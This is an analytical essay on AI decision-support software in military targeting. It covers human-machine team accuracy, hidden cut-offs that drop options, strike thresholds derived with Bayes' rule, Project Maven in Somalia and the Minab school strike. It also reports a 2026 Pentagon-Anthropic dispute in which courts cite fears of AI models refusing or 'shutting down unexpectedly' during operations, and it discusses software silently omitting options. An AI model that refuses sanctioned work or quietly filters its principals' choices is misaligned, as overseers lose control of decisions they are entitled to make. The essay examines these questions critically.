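The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke replied in 2023 that armies are more likely to get minotaurs, which have a beast's head on a human body. They argue that software is improving quickly at planning and coordinating a battle, while robots still struggle to climb stairs or cross rubble. An army that gives each job to the human or machine that does it better could end up with machines directing people.

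A single system can be both a centaur and a minotaur. A commander who uses software to match aircraft to targets looks like the head of a centaur. The crew that receives a time, a place and a weapon from that software is closer to the body of a minotaur, carrying out the software's instructions, especially if nobody can tell them why the target was chosen. Whether they could refuse on moral grounds depends on how much of the reasoning they are given.

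Bode would probably reject both images, because each has a single head. She argues that agency, the ability to make choices and act, is distributed because it arises from the way people and machines interact and belongs wholly to neither. The software lets an analyst see patterns across millions of records, but strips out context the analyst would need to understand the behaviour behind them. Much earlier human choices about how to label data or design the display also shape the machine's output. She places each practice on a spectrum according to how much room it leaves for people, and suggests that armed forces map their own practices. She thinks a tilt towards the machine may matter less in data processing than in nominating targets. The spectrum has no unit of measurement, so two observers could place the same headquarters at different points.

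### When a team beats its better member

In chess, teams of a human and a computer, known as centaurs, once beat the best computers, but the programs improved until the human had little left to add. In other fields, adding a person to a good machine can make the results worse, even if the person catches many mistakes.

Suppose a machine classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong, an accuracy of 90 per cent. A reviewer corrects 30 of the errors but also overturns 50 correct answers. That leaves 100 − 30 + 50 = 120 errors and lowers accuracy to 88 per cent. The reviewer would remember the 30 corrections but have no reason to notice the 50 new errors. If the reviewer would have scored 80 per cent alone, the team is more accurate than the reviewer but less accurate than the machine.

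The team is more accurate than the machine alone only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the machine gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the reviewer corrects 30 of the 100 errors. The reviewer must then overturn fewer than 30 of the 900 correct answers, or 3.3 per cent. A person can help much less by overruling a more accurate machine. If the machine improves to 99 per cent accuracy, a reviewer who still catches three in ten errors will correct only 3, and must overturn fewer than 3 of the 990 correct answers.

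This arithmetic matches the findings of the best-known review of the evidence, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

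The average includes both gains and losses. Teams tended to outperform both people and AI working alone where the people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. In a bird-identification task, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. Teams also performed worse in tasks that required a decision and better when they had to create something.

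Those experiments used systems that are now several generations old, so their figures are dated, but the difficulty seems to persist. Turchi and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still find that people usually do better with AI help than alone, but that teams rarely outperform both the person and the AI working separately. They attribute the shortfall to more than poor explanations or misplaced trust, and map six factors that designers have to consider together: the setting, the assumed theory of how people decide, the people, the AI's abilities, the interaction, and how the result is evaluated. They based the map on workshops and a reading of other research, not on a new trial, so it suggests conditions for joint gains without showing how much each contributes.

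One suggestion that fits targeting well is to ask how much the person's information overlaps with the machine's. A reviewer who looks at the same image as the classifier has little to add unless they can interpret it better. A civil affairs officer who has just heard that a school moved into the warehouse knows something that no image shows. The officer also needs to know when to distrust the machine, and Turchi and colleagues say it helps if the system can flag unfamiliar inputs. Whether people use such signals well, or trust a machine too much or too little, is a separate question for experiments.

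All of this concerns tasks that can be scored. Turchi and colleagues note that the problem is fairly well defined in chess or weather forecasting, while in city planning people disagree about what the problem is. Accuracy can mislead in the vehicle example as well. Suppose the 30 errors the reviewer corrected were all civilian lorries that the machine had labelled as launchers, and the 50 correct answers the reviewer wrongly overruled were all real launchers. The team is less accurate than the machine alone, but it has taken 30 civilian vehicles off the target list. Whether the team is better depends on how much a lorry driver's life matters compared with an escaped launcher, a value judgement that the accuracy figure leaves out.

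### What the list leaves out

A machine that drafts options can settle such a judgement before any commander sees it. For example, the launcher case from earlier could include a third option, a smaller bomb dropped now, with a 0.85 chance of destroying the launcher and 2 expected civilian deaths. V is again the launcher's worth in lives, and leaving the launcher alone scores 0.

| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian deaths | Score if V = 5 | Score if V = 2 |
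|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 0.9 | 3 | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Small bomb now | 0.85 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.3 |
| Wait until it drives off | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a programmer, to keep the screen tidy, hides every option with less than a 0.7 chance of success. Only the two bombs remain. An officer with V at 5 would have waited, but now picks the small bomb, and expected deaths rise from 0.2 to 2. An officer with V at 2 also picks it, though by that officer's own values it is worse than leaving the launcher alone. Both officers compared the options and chose the less harmful one, and both may well feel that they exercised judgement. Although nobody entered a value for civilian lives, the cut-off had the effect of one, because it removed the best choice for anyone with V below 7.2.

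The omission also matters legally. The least harmful attack on a list may still be disproportionate, and a commander can't tell which precautions were feasible from a list that no longer includes the alternatives.

Some remedies are fairly simple. The software can always list "do nothing" as an option and work out its consequences as carefully as those of the others, including the rockets the launcher might fire tonight. It can show the assumptions behind each option, such as the date of the population count and the cut-off itself, and let the officer change them and see how the ranking shifts. It can also show what it discarded and why, but a planner may generate hundreds of combinations, and showing them all would bring back the overload the software is there to relieve. A compromise would be to show the best discarded option on each measure, so that the option with the fewest expected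 deaths always appears, even if it came last on speed.

Language models make the last remedy harder. A program that scores hundreds of combinations can list the ones it rejected, but a model that writes three courses of action may never have produced a fourth. The staff could ask it separately for a plan that puts civilian safety first, or write one themselves before they look at the model's plans. Human staffs also steer their commanders, by setting a favourite plan between two weak ones, but a commander can call in the officer who drafted the plans and ask what the staff threw away. Trials of option-writing software mostly measure its speed and the quality of its plans, which doesn't show what it left out.

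### Is a human signature enough?

If the cut-off shaped the choice, it is less clear who answers for the strike. One view is that the officer who authorises it does. On this view, the law of war applies to people, so a named human with the authority to refuse is enough to keep the chain of responsibility intact. An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, defends the Israeli army's practice along these lines. According to the article, the army uses AI only to gather intelligence at an early stage, other staff then corroborate the findings, and legal advisers check both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack.

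Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine reports of the same army's systems since October 2023 and are more pessimistic. They argue that such software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They worry about the early stage, which reassures the writer in JUSTICE. Later checks can correct the software's mistakes if it only collects facts, but if it determines who comes under suspicion, later staff start from that suspicion and look for reasons to drop it.

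The defence relies on written procedures and the army's own statements, and the criticism relies on reported use, so neither shows what reviewers actually do. It would help to know how long they spend on each nomination and how often they reject one. Those figures would still need careful interpretation, because a reviewer who approves nearly everything may be careless or may be working with a very accurate machine.

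Critics of relying on a person's signature usually ask whether that person had enough time, enough information and the power to refuse. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the strong legal argument that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse missed precautions. That argument puts some of the responsibility on whoever set the pace.

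In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar distinguishes between software that displays what sensors have gathered and software that produces finished target profiles. With the first, an officer can still weigh the facts and decide who may be a lawful target. With the second, she argues, the software has already selected the features that count, and the officer approves a conclusion without the context that gave the data meaning. This is persuasive when a profile arrives without the underlying data, but she goes too far in applying it to target profiles in general, because an officer with an hour and access to the original video can check the profile against it. Much depends on whether the display allows this check and whether anyone expects the officer to make it.

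Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, accept the common view that pressing a button when a computer prompts you, without understanding, is not an acceptable level of control. They also describe two briefings that commanders use to keep control over people. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, and in a back briefing they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission and what could go wrong.

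These briefings bear on the best argument for the signature, which is that commanders have always approved work they could not check. A general does not recount the houses on a map, but can question the captain who counted them, notice hesitation, and discipline the captain for lying. An AI-DSS can produce something like a back briefing by listing its assumptions, but nobody can hold it to account for them. Human chains do not always work well either, so a comparison with AI has to use staffs as they actually perform. Madison and colleagues recall the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people after poor intelligence and bad communication.

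The power to refuse is the hardest of the three for an outsider to observe. An officer may have a reject button but face pressure not to use it from a commander who asks every evening why the approval count is low. If rejection requires a written reason and approval requires only a tap, the design favours approval regardless of the regulations.

### Blame, crime and explanation

Legal and moral responsibility can differ. Under international law, a state answers for what its armed forces do, whichever software they used. Criminal guilt is narrower, since courts generally judge commanders on what they knew or should have known at the time. An officer who reasonably relied on a wrong estimate may therefore have committed no crime. If the programmer also acted reasonably, a mistake can kill civilians without any individual being criminally guilty. Bode notes that legal scholars have long discussed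 such "responsibility gaps", and that some would share responsibility among the people who design and use a system.

The moral danger may instead be that too much blame lands on one person. Bode borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish to describe how the last human in a chain absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In the launcher case, a programmer set the cut-off, a staff officer loaded an old population count, and a commander demanded answers within two minutes. The duty officer who picked the small bomb from a list of two would be the easiest to punish.

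Better records could spread the blame more fairly. If the software logs who set the cut-off, the risk dial and the time limit, investigators can trace a value judgement to the person who made it, who may outrank the person who signed off. The logs help only if somebody investigates and publishes the findings. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. By mid-July the Pentagon had issued no official statement. Without one, outsiders can't tell who approved what, or what information any machine had given them.

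### A rule for weapons, but not for advice

The main American policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that these systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

The directive doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate or require a human in the loop. Its scope matters more for an AI-DSS, because it covers functions such as cueing and ranking targets only when they form part of a weapon system. A program on a headquarters computer that ranks targets for a whole corps is not a weapon. Senior reviewers might therefore examine a missile that chooses between two vehicles, but not the software that put both vehicles on the target list. The law of war still binds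 everyone who uses the list, and other Pentagon rules on software may apply. But the directive leaves the judgement behind a recommendation largely to whoever buys and configures the system.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude runs inside Maven, raised the question of whether a supplier may set its own limits. The Pentagon asked for the right to use AI models for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic was willing to adapt its policies but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. His objection to the weapons was therefore mainly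 about prediction, and a better model could in principle remove it.

The government responded that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post reported by Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts these steps and calls the government's supporting record "slim".

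Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that two courts then reached different results under different statutes. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation made under a law concerned with sabotage by an "adversary" and permanently blocked the measures based on that law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a law that covers risks from "any person". The majority held that this law requires no hostile intent, and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot change the model after delivery.

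The evidence for the Pentagon's fear was modest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges asked only whether the fear was reasonable, and two of the three thought it was. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. According to Steptoe, the third judge read the law as requiring malicious intent.

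The case is still open. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed similar rulings before.

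Neither Anthropic's position nor the Pentagon's settles who makes the judgments in a headquarters. Anthropic's limit on weapons excludes machines that attack by themselves, so it permits software that ranks targets for a person to approve. Villar complains that such a limit makes human approval look like the main safeguard. The Pentagon's phrase also leaves the question open, because "lawful" includes proportionality, which someone still has to judge.

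A model that refuses in mid-operation, as the Pentagon fears, applies a standard that the commander didn't set. So does a model that leaves an option off a list because of a hidden cut-off, but the commander can see a refusal and may not notice a missing option. Changing supplier doesn't remove the second problem, because whoever tunes the new model will influence which options a commander sees. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

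## Precision: better estimates and the values inside them

The benefit people most often expect from military AI is better information, which officers usually call precision. The word covers several achievements, and a force can have one without the others. A weapon is precise when it lands where the crew aimed it. An identification is precise when the object or person at that spot is what the staff believe it to be. A harm estimate is precise when a strike kills and injures about as many civilians as the planners expected.

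Each of these has a correct answer, in principle. Investigators can measure the distance from the aim point to the crater, find out who was in the building and count the dead. Evidence about precision therefore shows whether people and machines got the facts right, but not how sure a commander ought to be before attacking or how many deaths are too many.

Guided weapons have made aiming very accurate, but militaries have not become as good at identifying targets. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), the US Army officer Matthew Fecteau points out that a munition can hit its coordinates perfectly while the intelligence behind them is wrong. Accuracy then makes the mistake deadlier, because a less accurate bomb might have missed the people the staff had mistaken for fighters.

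An attack in Syria in 2019 shows how identification can go wrong in stages. During the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, image-recognition software from Project Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a passenger named Barakat later said he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle and the weapon hit it, but people drew the wrong conclusion about the men inside.

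### Estimating the harm before a strike

Planners work out the likely harm to civilians through a procedure called collateral damage estimation. In simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Staff confirm the target and mark the homes, schools, clinics and other civilian objects around it.
2. They use data from weapons tests to draw the area that blast and fragments could reach. If nothing civilian lies inside it, they can stop there.
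3. If something does, they look for a way to shrink or move the area. They might choose a smaller bomb, shift the aim point, or delay the fuze so that the bomb buries itself and the soil absorbs some of the fragments.
4. If civilians are still within reach, staff estimate how many will be there at the planned hour and what share of them the weapon would kill or injure.
5. They compare the result with the limits that determine how senior the approving officer must be.

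The suspected drone warehouse on the edge of town shows what a better estimate can change. Suppose the large bomb would reach 12 neighbouring houses and the small one 3. Planning tables list five people per house at night and an average of 1.5 by day, and staff expect a bomb to kill one in five of the people it reaches. At night, the large bomb would kill 12 × 5 × 0.2 = 12 people. Drone video later reveals that six civilian loaders work in the warehouse during the day, and any daytime strike would kill them all.

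| Attack | Expected civilian deaths from planning tables | Expected deaths once staff know about the loaders |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, night | 12 | 12 |
| Large bomb, day | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Small bomb, night | 3 | 3 |
| Small bomb, day | 0.9 | 6.9 |

The small bomb is the better choice in both columns, provided it would do enough damage to the drones. The tables point to a strike by day, but the video shows that night would be safer. A commander who relied on the tables would have expected about one death and caused about seven. With the estimates from the video, a commander who would accept two deaths to destroy the warehouse, but not three, no longer has an acceptable way to strike.

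Software could count people from recent video instead of relying on tables, or test hundreds of combinations of weapon, aim point and hour. This is probably the most direct way better facts could spare civilians, though it will work only if the commander wants to spare them and is free to choose another option.

A target may be easiest to identify at the hour when a strike would endanger the most civilians. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation of 884 American and coalition air operations, which found that night strikes caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, explained that forces can more easily find a suspect at home at night, but the suspect's family is there too. The comparison doesn't prove that the hour caused the casualties, because night strikes often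 supported ground raids and may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that a staff can unintentionally raise the expected harm by scheduling strikes for the surest identification.

Even a careful estimate contains choices about values, because the data don't determine which figure to put on the screen. If the loaders come to work only every other day, using the small bomb by day would kill 0.9 people on some days and 6.9 on others. The average is 3.9, but a cautious staff might report 6.9 because it would rather overstate the danger than be surprised by it.

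Someone also has to decide who counts as a civilian. The Intercept (2020) reported experts' concern that looser American targeting standards could lead the military to count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. The same misclassification could distort an estimate made before a strike. If staff assume that every man in a warehouse is a fighter, the estimate will leave out the six loaders, however exact the data on blast and fragments.

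### Why half the people a good classifier flags may be civilians

Suppose a town has 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are combatants. A classifier finds 95 per cent of the combatants and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,940 | 98,060 | 100,000 |

Only 950 of the 1,940 people flagged, or 49 per cent, are combatants. Just 1 per cent of civilians are wrongly flagged, but there are 99 times as many civilians as combatants, so the civilians flagged outnumber the combatants found.

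The seller could truthfully say that the classifier labels 99 per cent of the population correctly. A program that flagged nobody would do equally well, since 99,000 of the 100,000 people are civilians. Overall accuracy is therefore of very little use in judging whether a flagged person is a combatant. A commander needs to know what share of flagged people are combatants, which depends on the base rate, or how common combatants are in the group the software searches.

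Bayes' rule gives the relationship in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of combatants flagged ÷ share of civilians flagged)

Here the odds that a person is a combatant are 1 to 99 before the flag, and the flag multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95. That gives odds of 95 to 99, or a probability of about 49 per cent. The same flag would be right about 9 per cent of the time if one person in 1,000 were a combatant, and 91 per cent of the time if one in ten were. Testing the classifier on a population with a different base rate from the town's can therefore give a commander far too much confidence in a flag, or too little, even if the classifier works equally well in both places.

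A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another classifier, equally good but using unrelated evidence, examines the 1,940 people flagged by the first. It would flag about 903 of the 950 combatants and 10 of the 990 civilians, so almost 99 per cent of the people flagged twice would be combatants. But if both classifiers rely on the same wrong address list, the second may repeat the first's errors, and so may a human reviewer who consults that list.

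### How sure is sure enough?

Whether 49 per cent, or even 99 per cent, is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a combatant, C1 the harm of a wrongful strike (an attack on a non-combatant), and C2 the harm of missing a real target.

- If the commander strikes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1.
- If the commander holds fire, the expected cost is p × C2.

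Striking has the lower expected cost when (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2. Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), and so the commander should act only if

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

This is the decision threshold. If a wrongful strike is 9 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. The person who passed both classifiers, at just under 99 per cent, is above the first threshold and slightly below the second. Two officers who agree on all the evidence about that person could therefore make opposite decisions if they weigh the two errors differently.

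The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the weighting implied by a given threshold. Anyone who sets a threshold has therefore in effect chosen a weighting, even if they thought they were only adjusting software.

| Threshold | Implied cost of a wrongful strike, if a missed target costs 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

Attacking people on the first flag alone, at 49 per cent, would mean treating a wrongful killing as slightly less bad than a missed target, which few officers would say they believe. If nothing else affects its choice, a force that attacks warehouses at 70 per cent is treating the bombing of a civilian warehouse as only 2.3 times as bad as missing a military one. Whoever sets the threshold makes this value judgement, so an engineer who picks 90 per cent because it gave the tidiest results in testing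 has made it for everyone who uses the system.

The two costs also vary from case to case. Missing a launcher that is about to fire costs more than missing an empty lorry, so one threshold for all targets is unlikely to suit anyone's values. And the formula so far leaves out bystanders, whom a strike may kill even if the identification is right. If H is the expected cost of harm to them, the condition becomes:

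p > (C1 + H) / (C1 + C2)

When C1 is 9 and C2 is 1, an H of 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95. If H is 1 or more, even certainty about the target doesn't justify the strike, so a good identification can't make up for a poor harm estimate.

Commanders can often look again before deciding. Suppose another drone pass would settle who the person is, but the small chance of losing the target adds an expected loss of 0.3 on the same scale. Leaving bystanders aside, striking now is better than looking again only if (1 − *p*) × 9 < 0.3, or *p* is above about 0.967. So a commander who can easily check should require more certainty before striking than one who can't. The legal rule of precautions supports the same conclusion.

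The formula can't establish whether an attack is lawful, because the law forbids attacks on civilians rather than letting commanders choose whatever minimises bad outcomes. NATO's doctrine adds a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. But someone still has to decide how much doubt triggers that presumption, so applying the legal rule also requires a threshold.

### Leaving the threshold to the commander

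A yellow box like those on Maven's video feed either appears or doesn't, so somebody has chosen a cut-off before the operator looks. The simplest improvement is to show a probability as well. This helps only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 in 100 of the objects it scores at 0.8 are labelled correctly. Many classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but fail this test, and one that passes in one region may fail in another where the base rate differs. A display could show the record behind the score, such as "analysts confirmed 62 of the last 100 detections like this one".

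The commander could then set the threshold with a control marked in weightings as well as probabilities. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 makes a wrongful strike count 11 times as much, which is hard to see from the probabilities alone. The risk dial in the design by Lowrance and colleagues gives the commander similar control, but its scale from 0 to 100 doesn't show what a setting means in lives or missed targets.

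The display should also show the weakest case that the setting lets through. If 97 per cent of the people above a 0.9 threshold are combatants, a person just above the threshold still has about a one-in-ten chance of being a civilian. An officer who sees only the 97 per cent average will think the system is more cautious than it is.

Designers can keep separate thresholds for separate actions. Sending a drone to look at a harmless lorry wastes a few minutes, so a threshold of 0.1 might be sensible for that, while attacking the lorry would need a far higher one. But a tired operator may come to read a box as "target" when the engineers meant "worth a look". Different symbols for the two would help, as would a rule against nominating a target from the "worth a look" symbol alone.

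One can reasonably object to leaving all this to the commander. Officers disagree widely about acceptable harm, and someone whose unit is under fire may lower the threshold. Senior commanders and lawyers could instead set a minimum threshold for each kind of target. The commander on the spot could raise it to be more careful, but not lower it. Civilians' safety would then depend less on who was on duty. But the force would also miss some targets, which could lead to the deaths of soldiers or civilians elsewhere.

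### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, the casualty monitor Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia, one of the first places where American forces used AI detection. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven dates the software's arrival at Somalia's Baledogle airbase to December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the analysis, notes that US special forces were stationed at the base. Airwars compared alleged American strikes in the two years up to December 2017 with those in the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last row shows deaths divided by strikes.

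| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike, but a few very deadly strikes could have produced that increase. The rise from one in seven strikes to one in five could also be chance, since one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine.

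The government had also changed the rules for strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept reported that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Donald Bolduc, who then led American special operations in Africa, said that the proof needed before attacking someone had "changed dramatically". In the formula, this is a lower threshold, which alone would be expected to produce more strikes and more wrongful ones, even if the quality of identification stayed the same. The change came during the "before" period, so that period includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

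According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept also mentions that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military used private contractors more. The rise in strikes fits Maven's aims of finding more targets and speeding up the targeting cycle. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that didn't. The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

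The number of civilian deaths is also disputed. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic report on an investigation by The Guardian, contrasts the six Somali civilian deaths that US Africa Command acknowledges over its years of operations with Airwars' estimate of up to 170. If Airwars' figure is closer to the truth, the military's own records are a poor basis for judging whether its software works.

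The published analysis included no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", which is a claim about what the software can do and doesn't address the Somali figures.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm, though a reader might infer that from the headline. The software was also much weaker then. Manson reports that the first models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 per cent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. A better study today might therefore reach a different result, but it would need the military's records of which strikes used the software,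 what the software displayed and what threshold the unit applied.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial American inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's findings are still provisional because they rely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's full inquiry, which the Pentagon has not published.

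The clearest failure was outdated data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing it from the base by 2017, and brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. In 2019, an American analyst recorded changes, but in a system not connected to the database that informs targeting. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that later reviews of the building also left the main database unchanged.

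The missiles seem to have gone where planners sent them, but the school had been misidentified. That error would have made any harm estimate wrong too, because an estimate based on the same record would count the school as the target instead of as a place to protect.

A database entry such as "Revolutionary Guard facility" usually carries no probability, so a planner who takes it at face value treats it as certain. Suppose that one in every 50 entries as old as Minab's now describes a civilian site. The entry alone would then support a probability of 0.98 that the site is military. That is enough to strike for someone who counts a wrongful strike as 9 times as bad as a missed target, but not for someone who counts it as 99 times as bad. When the possible mistake is striking a school full of children, even 99 seems low. A display showing each entry's age and when someone had last checked it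 would at least have given planners a reason to ask whether the entry was still correct.

AI was part of the process, but nobody has shown publicly that it caused the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with the wrong classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used Maven to do much of the work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Zee News finds no evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

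The officials criticized how people used the software. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it isn't clear why. Palantir said that it wasn't responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Both accounts may be true. A program can work as its contract specifies while its users believe it performs a check that nobody built. The software can then reduce precision without making an error, because people stop looking for mistakes they think it will catch.

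In June, three months before Bloomberg's account, Fecteau argued that the failure probably came from flawed intelligence and the fog of war, not AI. Later evidence supports him about the intelligence. He also wrote that people had validated the strike with satellite imagery, which is harder to reconcile with a football pitch that had been visible for years. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says that investigators found outdated imagery among the causes. If so, the human check may have repeated the database's mistake instead of catching it.

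Several human decisions made such a mistake harder to catch. The administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time for checking. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. These teams map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike, but none of their members reviewed the Minab site. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. But anyone who removes a check accepts a higher chance of error, as does anyone who lowers a threshold.

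After the strike, Palantir gave Maven tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. One person familiar with the work said the tools had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, since machines are good at comparing dates and records, but without numbers nobody can tell how many errors the tools miss. They also can't find an analyst's note in a system they aren't connected to.

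The Los Angeles Times reported in September that a United Nations fact-finding mission had concluded that the United States had not done all it could to check what the building was, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The Straits Times reported in October that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold back their own report until after the November elections at the earliest. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. Officials have described the inquiry as nearly complete for several months, so the Pentagon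 could still delay the report under that bill by not declaring it finished.

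## Speed: time saved and time left for judgement

In a message that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, Admiral Cooper promised that humans will make the final decisions and wrote that AI can do work in seconds that once took hours or even days. If people still decide, the tools mainly speed up preparation, such as gathering data, finding free aircraft and drafting options.

Preparation can get faster without speeding up the decision. For example, a commander might receive options at 10:19 and give the order at 10:20. If the options arrive at 10:02 instead, the commander may use the extra 17 minutes to weigh them and still give the order at 10:20, or may give the order at 10:03. Officials tend to call both of these faster decisions, but a commander who gives the order at 10:03 still has only one minute to think.

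### A 20-minute window

Suppose the launcher in the residential street will drive off in 20 minutes, and the commander can't weigh the options until the staff has prepared them. Then:

time for weighing = window − preparation time

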